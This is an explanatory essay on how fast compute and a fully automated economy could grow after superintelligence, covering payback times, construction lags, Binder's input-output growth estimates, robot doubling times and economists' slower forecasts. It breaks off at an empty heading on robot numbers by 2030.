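# Physical and industrial limits on how fast compute could grow after superintelligence

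## What compute growth consists of and how its speed is bounded

Compute is the capacity to perform computation, measured in operations per second or, for a data centre, in the watts of computing equipment it can run. AI companies need compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and to run the finished model. In the first half of the 2020s, the world's supply of compute grew several-fold a year, while people still did nearly all the work of designing chips, building factories and connecting power.

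AI may eventually take over that work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do and, with suitable robots, their physical work too. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Either could bring about full automation, in which AI and robots do all the work in production, so a shortage of labour no longer limits output. Other limits would remain. A chip factory takes time to build, a solar farm has to run for a while before it has generated as much energy as was used to make it, and nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat.

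### The four factors

The amount of useful computation in the world depends on how many chips exist, how much power there is to run them, how many operations they perform per joule of energy (a joule is one watt for one second), and how well the software uses those operations. As a formula:

effective compute = software gain × operations per joule × watts of chips running

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software, so an algorithm that halves the work counts the same as doubling the hardware. Physical compute depends on how many watts of chips are running, which is limited by either the power the existing chips can draw or the power the electricity system delivers, whichever is lower. Doubling chip production therefore adds no compute if the new chips are still waiting for a grid connection.

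Expanding the supply of chips and power is a physical process, because materials must be mined, refined and assembled. Improving operations per joule is only partly physical. A better chip design is knowledge, but physics limits how efficient it can be, and it has no effect until factories make the new chips. Software is the exception, because a better algorithm can run on machines already installed.

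The delays are shortest for software and longest for building chip factories (fabs). *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the main delay in improving software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Introducing a new chip technology in fabs and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new fabs takes years. AI might shorten all of these delays, but their order would probably stay the same, which explains why software could improve rapidly while chip technology and production are only beginning to speed up.

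### Where growth stood in late 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak electricity demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips sold by the five largest makers by each chip's rated maximum power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and similar overhead. The estimate measures capacity, so actual consumption is lower, and part of the final quarter is extrapolated. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives only "tens of gigawatts" for the middle of 2026, but adds that the power requirements of data centres have been doubling roughly every year. At that pace the total would be near 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

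The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak rate of 8-bit operations of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running, because chips take a quarter or two to enter service after they are sold. The stock tripled during 2025, which is close to the 2.8-fold growth implied by the factors above. Power doubled, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so compute would grow by a factor of 2 times 1.4.

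Peak operations are a theoretical specification and can understate growth in usable capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares raw compute with the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Raw compute grew 2.6-fold over the year, while agent capacity, which is closer to actual use, grew 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, has the newest figures. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. These figures cover sales of new chips, whereas the tripling in 2025 was growth in the total stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth should eventually slow from threefold to the same rate.

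The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster, by a factor of five a year since 2020. (Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of about four is still cited.) Training compute can grow faster than chip production for a while because training runs have been getting longer and the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and longer ones stop making economic sense. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world total, they will hold about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. The 2.5-fold figure is therefore the better starting point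 for a study of physical limits.

### Growth rates, payback and lag

Exponential growth rates provide a common measure for comparing such trends with physical limits. A quantity that grows exponentially at rate g per year multiplies by e^g each year, where e is about 2.718, and doubles every 0.69/g years.

| What grows | Multiple per year | Rate g per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed by AI data centres | 2 | 0.69 | 12 months |
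| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Stock of AI compute during 2025 | 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 1.61 | 5.2 months |

If g is 35 per year, a quantity growing at that rate doubles about every week. Over a full year it would multiply by more than a million billion, not by 35.

The most useful bound on g comes from payback time, which is how long a sector's capital must run to produce what is needed to replace that capital. The idea carries most of the argument in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), one of a series by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time P is ten days. Now suppose that every joule from a field of such panels goes into making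 more panels. In one day the field produces a tenth of the energy needed to build a second field of the same size, so it grows by a tenth per day, and it cannot grow faster even if everything else is free. In general:

g ≤ 1/P

For the panels, this comes to 36.5 per year, or a doubling every 6.9 days. The doubling time is shorter than the ten-day payback time because the first new panels immediately start helping to make more.

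The same reasoning covers steel mills, which need steel, and machine-tool makers, which need machine tools. Each sector's payback time sets an upper bound on the growth rate of the whole economy, and the longest payback time sets the lowest bound. Even that bound can be far above the rate the economy could reach. In Binder's calculation from US industrial data, with robots and AI replacing workers, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, 0.111 years, which would permit growth at a rate of 9 per year. But the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output, is only 1.15 per year, because every sector has to supply the others as well as itself.

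Payback also ignores waiting. Builders have to commit energy and materials to a project some time before it produces anything, and in a fast-growing economy that delay, the lag, is expensive. Call it T. The capacity that starts up today drew on the output of a time T ago, when the whole system was smaller by a factor of e^(gT). Each unit of new capacity therefore costs e^(gT) times as much, relative to the size of the economy it joins, and the bound becomes an equation for the highest possible rate:

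g × P × e^(gT) = 1

When T is zero, this gives g = 1/P. Otherwise, g appears both on its own and in the exponent, and the simplest way to solve for it is to guess a value and correct it.

Take one of Binder's designs for a fast-reproducing solar power system, with a payback time of 10.4 days. Without lag it could grow at 365/10.4, or 35 per year. The energy that goes into it waits 2.4 days on average before the system delivers power. At a rate of 35 the economy grows by 26% in 2.4 days, which raises the effective payback time to 13.1 days and lowers the rate to 28. But at a rate of 28 the wait costs less, only 20%, and this allows a rate slightly above 29. Another round or two and the answer settles at 29, with a doubling time of 8.7 days where the lag-free figure was 7.2. (Both leave out the energy needed to build the factories that make the equipment, which lowers the bound further.)

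A lag of 2.4 days reduces the growth rate only modestly here because it is short compared with the payback time. Binder's quickest design has a payback time of 1.7 days and a mean lag of 1.8 days, and the lag cuts its rate from 210 to 109. The equation above, which uses a single value of T, would give a little under 120. Binder's figure is lower because it spreads the energy over the actual waiting times of the different production steps. The penalty for waiting grows exponentially with the length of the wait, so the slow steps reduce the rate more than the average lag suggests.

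Construction time can limit growth more than any other factor. Without construction delays, a hypothetical sector with a payback time of one month could grow at a rate of 12 per year and double every three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. If the sector had to wait two years for each addition, its growth rate would fall to about 1.2 per year and its doubling time would rise to seven months. This somewhat overstates the effect. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) points out that builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is only about half the construction time. A one-year lag gives a growth rate of 1.9 per year and a doubling time of four and a half months, which is still much longer than three weeks.

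### Speed limits and ceilings

Payback times and lags limit how fast the stock of computers can grow, but its eventual size depends on land for solar panels, minerals, and how much heat the planet can shed. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a rough ceiling for Earth. AI's share of electricity use could rise perhaps 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply AI's power use by about 300,000, which is about 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take 18 years. At one every 8.7 days, it would take a little over five months, so growth that fast could not last even a year on Earth.

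Ceilings can also slow growth before they are reached. The finite stock of copper, for example, may slow growth long before the copper runs out. As miners exhaust the richest ores, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, and the extra machinery lengthens the payback time of mining.

### The industrial explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines better than people at every intellectual task design still better machines. The fast scenario is the physical counterpart, in which growth in production accelerates once automated factories can build more automated factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) named this an "industrial explosion", but the idea is older. Binder cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson and 2023 arguments by the researcher Carl Shulman.

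Self-copying alone would give only steady exponential growth, since twice as many robots build twice as many robots in the same time. Growth accelerates only if technology improves. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before that happens. Forethought expects the process to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, because physical tasks are harder to automate and factories take longer to build than models take to train. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the initial doubling time of a fully automated economy at roughly a year.

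Production may not grow as fast as it could. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because the calculations assume full automation, and the highest rates also assume that owners reinvest everything. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect making a prediction about technology, namely that full automation will not happen. But even with full automation, it is unclear who would want the output. One reader of Part 1 objected that, as long as humans stay in control, an economy can grow only as fast as they want more things, and asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another answered that rival powers could put the output into an arms race,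 which has no natural stopping point. The first reader agreed that this could happen but doubted that it was the normal extension of today's economy. Their disagreement is about what governments and factory owners would choose to do, which input-output tables cannot show.

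## The growth rate of a fully automated economy using today's methods

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. One entry might give the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, missing by only a couple of percentage points. Today the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the results, which takes so long that the newest detailed tables cover 2017. Binder prefers these tables to standard growth models, which are little help in an economy where machines have to build the machines because they lump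 all capital into one dollar figure and all labour into another.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies the method to 398 US sectors. Binder assumes full automation but no other new technology, and asks how fast industry could then reproduce itself.

### The balance of output and inputs

Everything an industry makes in a year goes somewhere. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out capital, some becomes new capital, and people consume the rest. (Binder leaves out exports.) If every sector grows at the same rate g, then:

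output = inputs used up + replacement + new capital + consumption

x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c

Here x is the list of the sectors' yearly outputs in dollars. Each entry in table A gives how much of one good a sector uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. Each entry in B gives how much of one good a sector must own to produce a dollar of output a year, such as the lathes on its factory floor. D is the yearly replacement of that capital. The term gBx is the capital added each year when the stock grows at rate g. Binder finds the von Neumann growth rate by setting consumption to zero and solving for the largest possible g. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate.

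Two industries are enough to show how this works. Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines, with these invented requirements:

| Per dollar of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Machines that must be in place | $1.60 | $1.00 |

A tenth of the machines wear out each year. If m is the yearly output of materials and k the yearly output of machines, the two balances are:

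m = 0.2m + 0.5k

k = (g + 0.1) × (1.6m + k)

The first equation gives m = 0.625k. Substituting that into the second gives 1 = 2(g + 0.1), so g is 0.4 per year and the economy doubles every 1.7 years. In dollars, an economy that makes $100 of machines a year needs $62.50 of materials and a stock of machines worth $200. Of the new machines, $20 worth replace old ones, and the other $80 worth enlarge the stock by 40%.

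If the machines run twice as many hours, half as many are needed, so the stock is worth $100. Replacing the $10 that wears out leaves $90 of new machines, which enlarge the stock by 90%. Growth more than doubles because machines in this example wear out at the same rate however many hours they run, which Binder also assumes. If wear depended on output instead, his growth rates would fall only slightly, by about 0.03 per year with factories running around the clock.

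### What the US tables give

Binder estimates that, with free labour and today's working hours, a fully automated US economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 per year, doubling in 1.1 years. This estimate already includes the cost to industry of the roads, water systems and public power companies it relies on.

Labour would still have a cost, because robots and computers have to be built. Binder prices a humanoid robot body at $30,000, reasoning that its parts resemble a car's and that mass production should lower its cost to match. A robot working nearly every hour of the year at $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. For the AI, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a million billion operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight leading chips does about 30 times as much. Because people work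 about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, one server can do the work of about 130 people, and it costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre. Adding the robots and servers to the tables lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56.

Longer working hours raise the growth rate again. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, running around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance. Binder extends this level of production to other industries using data on their working hours, and gets a rate of 0.79. The right-hand column of the table below shows the rate without the pauses, though no real factory could run that way.

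| Growth rate per year | Today's hours | Around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and compute priced in | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier extraction as well | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With lags as well | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The extraction row doubles the capital that mines and wells need, since rapid growth would use up the best deposits. The lag row assumes that equipment waits a month on average before it is useful and that buildings wait six months, which corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so a year is not an aggressive assumption for robot crews working around the clock. With everything except consumption included, the economy grows at 0.59 per year and doubles in 1.2 years.

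A robot can pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes more than a year to double because robots are a small part of what has to grow. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, so the growth rate depends mainly on how fast buildings and machine tools can be produced. Because robots and compute are such small shares, making them ten times as expensive only lowers the growth rate with factories running around the clock from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, a doubling in 1.5 years. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the compute AI needs covers four orders of magnitude. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder granted that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computation as he assumed, though he expected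 falling costs to remove this constraint fairly soon.

Binder's automated economy would grow at 0.59 per year, more slowly than sales of AI computing power were growing in 2026 (0.92 per year). Compute can grow faster than the economy for as long as chips take a growing share of it and keep getting better. In an automated economy, raising data centres' share of total output from 0.5% to 16% would give compute five doublings beyond those of the economy as a whole. After that, with technology fixed, compute could grow only as fast as the industries that supply it.

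### Consumption and clean power

The bottom row of the table comes from a standard economic formula for how much a society should save:

growth rate = (λ − ρ) / η

Here λ is the von Neumann rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. Binder's figures fit an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.1. That ρ is high, but perhaps reasonable if people think a catastrophe might cut the future short. With these values, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year and the doubling time rises to 2.2 years.

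People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* with Rose Hadshar, acknowledged in a reply to a reader that their estimates implicitly assume full reinvestment, and that doublings would take five times as long if the present split continued. Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years would then become six years. Binder thinks the split would change, because building more factories today is pointless without workers to staff them, and automation removes that obstacle. He also expects competition to push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 per year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have about twice its output after two years.

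Switching away from fossil fuels would slow growth more than the main table suggests. Binder intends the table's doubled extraction costs to cover both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. When he models the replacement directly, using costs projected for 2030, the growth rate before any lags drops from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power (a doubling time of 1.4 years) and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage (1.5 years). Batteries account for most of the solar drop, since solar power without them would allow 0.68. One reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Adding lags and more storage would lower the solar figure further, so 0.59 best describes an economy that still burns fossil fuels. For one that does not, Binder gives a doubling time closer to two years than one at roughly today's costs, though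 far lighter solar designs might change this.

### Production without people

In Part 1, Binder replaces the workers but keeps everything industry buys only because it employs people. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) goes through the tables line by line and removes these purchases. Office buildings are the largest item, and others include payroll and personnel departments and the lunches a mining company buys for its miners. Part 3 also assumes that vehicles would be a tenth cheaper without driver's cabs, and plants a tenth cheaper without bathrooms and car parks, which is admittedly a rough guess.

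Without these costs, the growth rate rises from 0.79 to 1.15 per year before lags, and from 0.68 to 0.88 with them. The 0.68 starting point is higher than 0.59 because Part 3 leaves out costlier extraction and gives each industry its own lag, based on the fastest demonstrated construction. If utility-scale solar panels supply the power, however, the rate before lags is only 0.48. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains that electricity generation then has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which alone limits the whole economy's growth rate to 0.64.

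Binder then lets production methods change, but only to techniques that exist or once existed. Today's factories contain durable equipment because tying up money costs little. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billion-fold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so nearly all of the machine's service would come when it no longer mattered. Cheaper, less durable machines would be a better choice. Owners could also use more robot labour and less specialised equipment, and AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones. With all these changes and the lags, the growth rate reaches 1.28 per year, or 1.41 if Binder pushes the savings on durability to their estimated engineering limits. Those limits are shaky because the AI model Claude estimated them, component by component, and Binder notes that they are not based on measurements.

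Binder calculated the von Neumann rate for past versions of the US economy and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers improved production mostly by replacing workers with machinery. This raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per tonne of steel, and once labour is nearly free, only the capital matters. An old steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would therefore allow faster growth than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment, provided robots did the fifty jobs.

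To estimate the benefit, Binder matched 97 of the 398 sectors with their counterparts in older tables and had a computer choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each. Using only goods he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes of metal, and removing the costs of human presence, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 per year with lags included. Using all 97 sectors and the more speculative savings, he gets between 1.69 and 1.84. His central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling every four to eight months. The figures near 1 are much better supported than those near 2, and Binder has not recalculated the effect of poorer ores for any of them. Each further saving on capital also adds less to growth than the one before, because delays matter more as growth speeds up.

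### How fast robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, reached a similar answer with much simpler arithmetic. Their first method starts from US manufacturing in 2022, which added value equal to a little under half the value of its physical capital. This suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. That figure is a payback time, and with continuous reinvestment the capital would double in about a year and a half, although the calculation also ignores wear. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, and they settle on roughly a year or less.

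Their second method starts from a single humanoid robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that built the robot. For the robot population to double every year, new factories have to pay for themselves in about a year rather than ten, so the amount they add to each robot's cost rises tenfold. Rushing construction also costs extra. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering brings it back to about a year. This matches Binder's result, with the factories taking longer to pay off than the robots.

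The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on Part 1. Davidson and Hadshar are also less certain than their headline estimate of about one year implies. At the end of their appendix, they estimate that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

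Their forecast that the doublings will get shorter rests on experience curves, the tendency of costs in many industries to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. The number of doublings it takes to halve the cost varies widely:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 |
| US economy as a whole | 3 |
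| Energy industries | 2 to 10 |
| Chemical industries | 1 to 10 |

Halving the cost doubles the growth rate. If robots follow the economy-wide figure of three doublings per halving of cost, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. The total time, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... years, never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. The limit would be ten years with five doublings per halving and two years with one.

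Physical limits would cut short the series of ever-faster doublings, but perhaps not very early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 100 trillion robots as energy-efficient as the human body. The world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when they wrote, which leaves room for about 30 doublings. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would shrink a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. If it halved after every five, it would still fall to a few days. Populations of fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines that reproduce at such speeds are at least conceivable. The comparison doesn't show that they could also rebuild a whole industrial economy, and Davidson conceded to a reader that flies may be too simple a guide.

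A reader of Forethought's post argued that superintelligence should steepen the curve because it would learn more from each robot. Davidson thought a one-off gain was more likely. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would reach a given doubling time with ten billion robots instead of a hundred billion, and then continue along the same curve.

Binder's historical tables suggest a larger problem with experience curves. The curves measure cost, and much of the past fall in costs came from using fewer workers, which would do almost nothing for an economy whose labour is already cheap. Seventy years of such progress left the United States with a lower maximum growth rate than before. Engineers facing different prices would presumably look for ways to save capital instead, and AI would add far more engineers, but the old curves are poor evidence of how quickly they would succeed. Davidson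 and Hadshar also point out that robots need factories and infrastructure, any of which could improve more slowly and hold back the rest.

### Why economists expect far less

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2024, expects AI to add very little to economic growth. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024), he said that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade and that existing tools improve productivity by about 14% on average, which gives a gain of about 0.66% over ten years. His estimate was similar in June 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026) reported that he expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, and 1 to 1.5% more GDP. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected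 Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, with growth returning almost to its old trend once businesses have adopted the technology.

These forecasts treat AI as a tool that makes some existing work cheaper, which raises output once, whereas Binder models an economy that can manufacture its own workers, so its output compounds. Binder thinks Acemoglu in effect assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years, and notes that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But running a steel mill is quite different from writing code, and the low forecasts could prove right for the next few years. Even then, they would be little guide to how fast an economy that needs no human workers could grow.

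A better argument for slow growth allows for extensive automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but slowly. In an earlier version of the paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to "weak links". If tasks cannot easily replace one another, the few that people still do limit how much automating the others can raise output.

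Binder answers that the displaced workers can move to the weak links. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could do that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At a doubling every 1.2 years, a 20-fold increase takes a little over five years. This would delay the limit but not remove it, so Binder's argument relies on AI learning the remaining tasks by then.

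Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* (2026) argues that a self-reproducing economy would have fewer weak links than today's economy, because it needs welders and crane operators but no waiters or teachers. Binder broke the occupations it does need into tasks. More than half of the work is either unnecessary or could be done remotely, such as paperwork and coordination. Another 6% is operating vehicles and machines, 8% is inspecting and measuring, and 33% needs movement and manual skill. He guesses that a few percent of all the work would be beyond today's robot bodies even if AGI controlled them, such as threading floppy cables or fastening parts by touch inside a cabinet. Human workers could do these tasks during the first years, while engineers redesigned the equipment to make the tasks unnecessary.

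Part of the disagreement is also about what to measure. Economists count the value of output to consumers, and a thousand times more steel is not worth a thousand times more if haircuts and nursing stay scarce. Binder counts physical output without converting it into GDP. Industry could therefore expand very fast while GDP grows slowly. Physical output is the relevant measure for the supply of computing hardware.

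### What the averages may hide

Each sector in an input-output table is an average over many products, which can hide a single essential product that is so hard to make that it prevents growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that advanced chips were such a product. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more chip plants could make up for long delays. But he had not studied this in detail and acknowledged that the problem might be "hidden within a larger sector". The reader was not convinced that more spending could speed up such a complicated industry, and thought the problem might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

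The way the tables are built gives this worry some support. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses purchase data for 398 sectors, but its capital requirements come from only about 70 broader industries, so each sector is assigned the average for its group. A chip fab, which contains some of the most expensive equipment in the world, is therefore treated as no more capital-intensive than the rest of the electronics industry. This matters for advanced chips, despite their tiny share of the economy, because fabs are slow to build and few firms know how to equip them.

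Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, which helps test whether the US growth rate is unusually high. He used coarser tables with 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The US rate is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. Binder concludes that averaging over large sectors lowers the estimate, if anything. That may be right for ordinary goods, but the two calculations also use different capital data, and neither can reveal a bottleneck hidden by averaging in both sets of tables.

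Actual growth could be slower than Binder's maximum rate, even if that rate is correct. His figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026) finds that today's economy would need several years to get there. Governments might also block the transition. Binder doubts that they could keep doing so, because a state that banned the robots would fall behind its neighbours in wealth, and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals in arms production. He writes that "an automated economy could be built almost anywhere", but a chip bottleneck could make that harder. If every robot and data centre depends on plants in a few places, the governments that control those places could slow growth everywhere else, however profitable automation would be there. They would have much less leverage if ordinary chips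 from older plants are good enough.

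## The first years of converting today's economy

The US economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. It makes too little machinery and metal to grow at Binder's maximum rate immediately. Even if perfect robots arrived tomorrow, there would be too few machine tools to equip the factories that make machine tools. Part 2 of Binder's series estimates how long the conversion would take.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

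Binder starts with a simple case. Investors divert a fraction f of the economy's yearly output Y to a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. The sector's capital K then grows each year by:

dK/dt = gK + fY

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If that takes capital worth v years of the old economy's output, the time needed is:

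t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f)

The United States spends about 13% of its GDP on buildings, equipment and other physical capital, which Binder treats as roughly the most that investors could divert. At that level of investment, the economy would double in about five years. If investors diverted only 0.1% of GDP, it would take about twelve. The time depends on the logarithm of investment, so cutting investment more than a hundredfold adds only about seven years.

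### The planner's problem

The main model divides the economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each sector produces and where to build new capacity. No sector can produce more than its installed capital allows. The planner must also keep consumption at today's level and can invest only the remaining output.

The planner needs a goal, such as the most electricity or the most shoes at some future date. If that date is distant, the choice of goal makes little difference to most of the plan, according to the turnpike theorem, a result from 1950s growth economics. Just as a driver on a long trip does best to take the motorway, even if it lies in the wrong direction, and leave it only near the destination, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep to that mix for most of the period, and switch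 to shoes at the end. A country preparing for war and a country preparing for abundance might therefore build much the same things in the early years.

In the model, machinery and metals double within months because the economy starts with so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, including electricity, are the slowest of the most important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Everything uses energy, so Binder treats utilities output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

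| Years until utilities output reaches | Today's hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With factories running around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached the best mix and grows at close to its steady rate. Longer hours save almost two years on the first doubling because existing machines produce more.

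These times assume that new capital is productive immediately. If we include roughly the same lags for buildings and equipment as in Part 1, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4.

Consumption slows the conversion too. In the next table, factories run around the clock and the planner may invest no more than a given share of output.

| Largest share of output invested | First doubling, no lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
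|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand faster. With investment capped at 50% and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes 2.3 years, a little over half as long as the first. Even at 20%, close to what the United States invests today, utilities would double in just under six years without lags.

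Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would speed up growth only slightly. The economy holds about $50 trillion of this capital, much of it in housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would not need. In Binder's model, the planner can demolish it and reuse part of it, but the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner, even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large share. The gain is small because most of the capital is still making things people use, and houses contain few parts that a factory could use.

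The model assumes that automation already works and that the planner makes no mistakes. In practice, investors might hesitate and the first robot construction crews would have a lot to learn, which would slow the conversion. But the economy will probably have become partly automated before AGI arrives, which would shorten it. Binder does not estimate either effect, so "about four years" could easily be wrong by a couple of years in either direction.

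### AI directing human workers

The conversion could begin before there are many robots. Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar describe an earlier phase in which AI has taken over most office work and directs people who do physical work. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch the job and advise them. The AI could also use what it saw to reorganise whole factories, or to coordinate thousands of people on one project. This arrangement needs only advances in AI's cognitive abilities, so it could spread quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

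Davidson and Hadshar estimate that reorganisation alone could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. If AI brought every worker and firm up to those levels, and former office workers doubled the number of manual workers, the combined gain would be roughly 2 × 3 × 2. That would be a large gain, since utilities output in Binder's model takes about five years to grow eightfold.

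The estimated productivity gain is probably too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they hire better workers and own better equipment, so multiplying the factors counts some of the gain twice. Better advice also can't make a power station produce ten times as much electricity. Davidson and Hadshar call their figures uncertain, and they treat the gain as a one-time increase because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

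A smaller version fits well with Binder's results. Running factories around the clock speeds up the first doubling more than any other change in the model, and former office workers could staff the night shifts while robots were still scarce. Binder also expects idle factories to restart during the early boom and thinks more people might work in factories.

### How many robots by 2030

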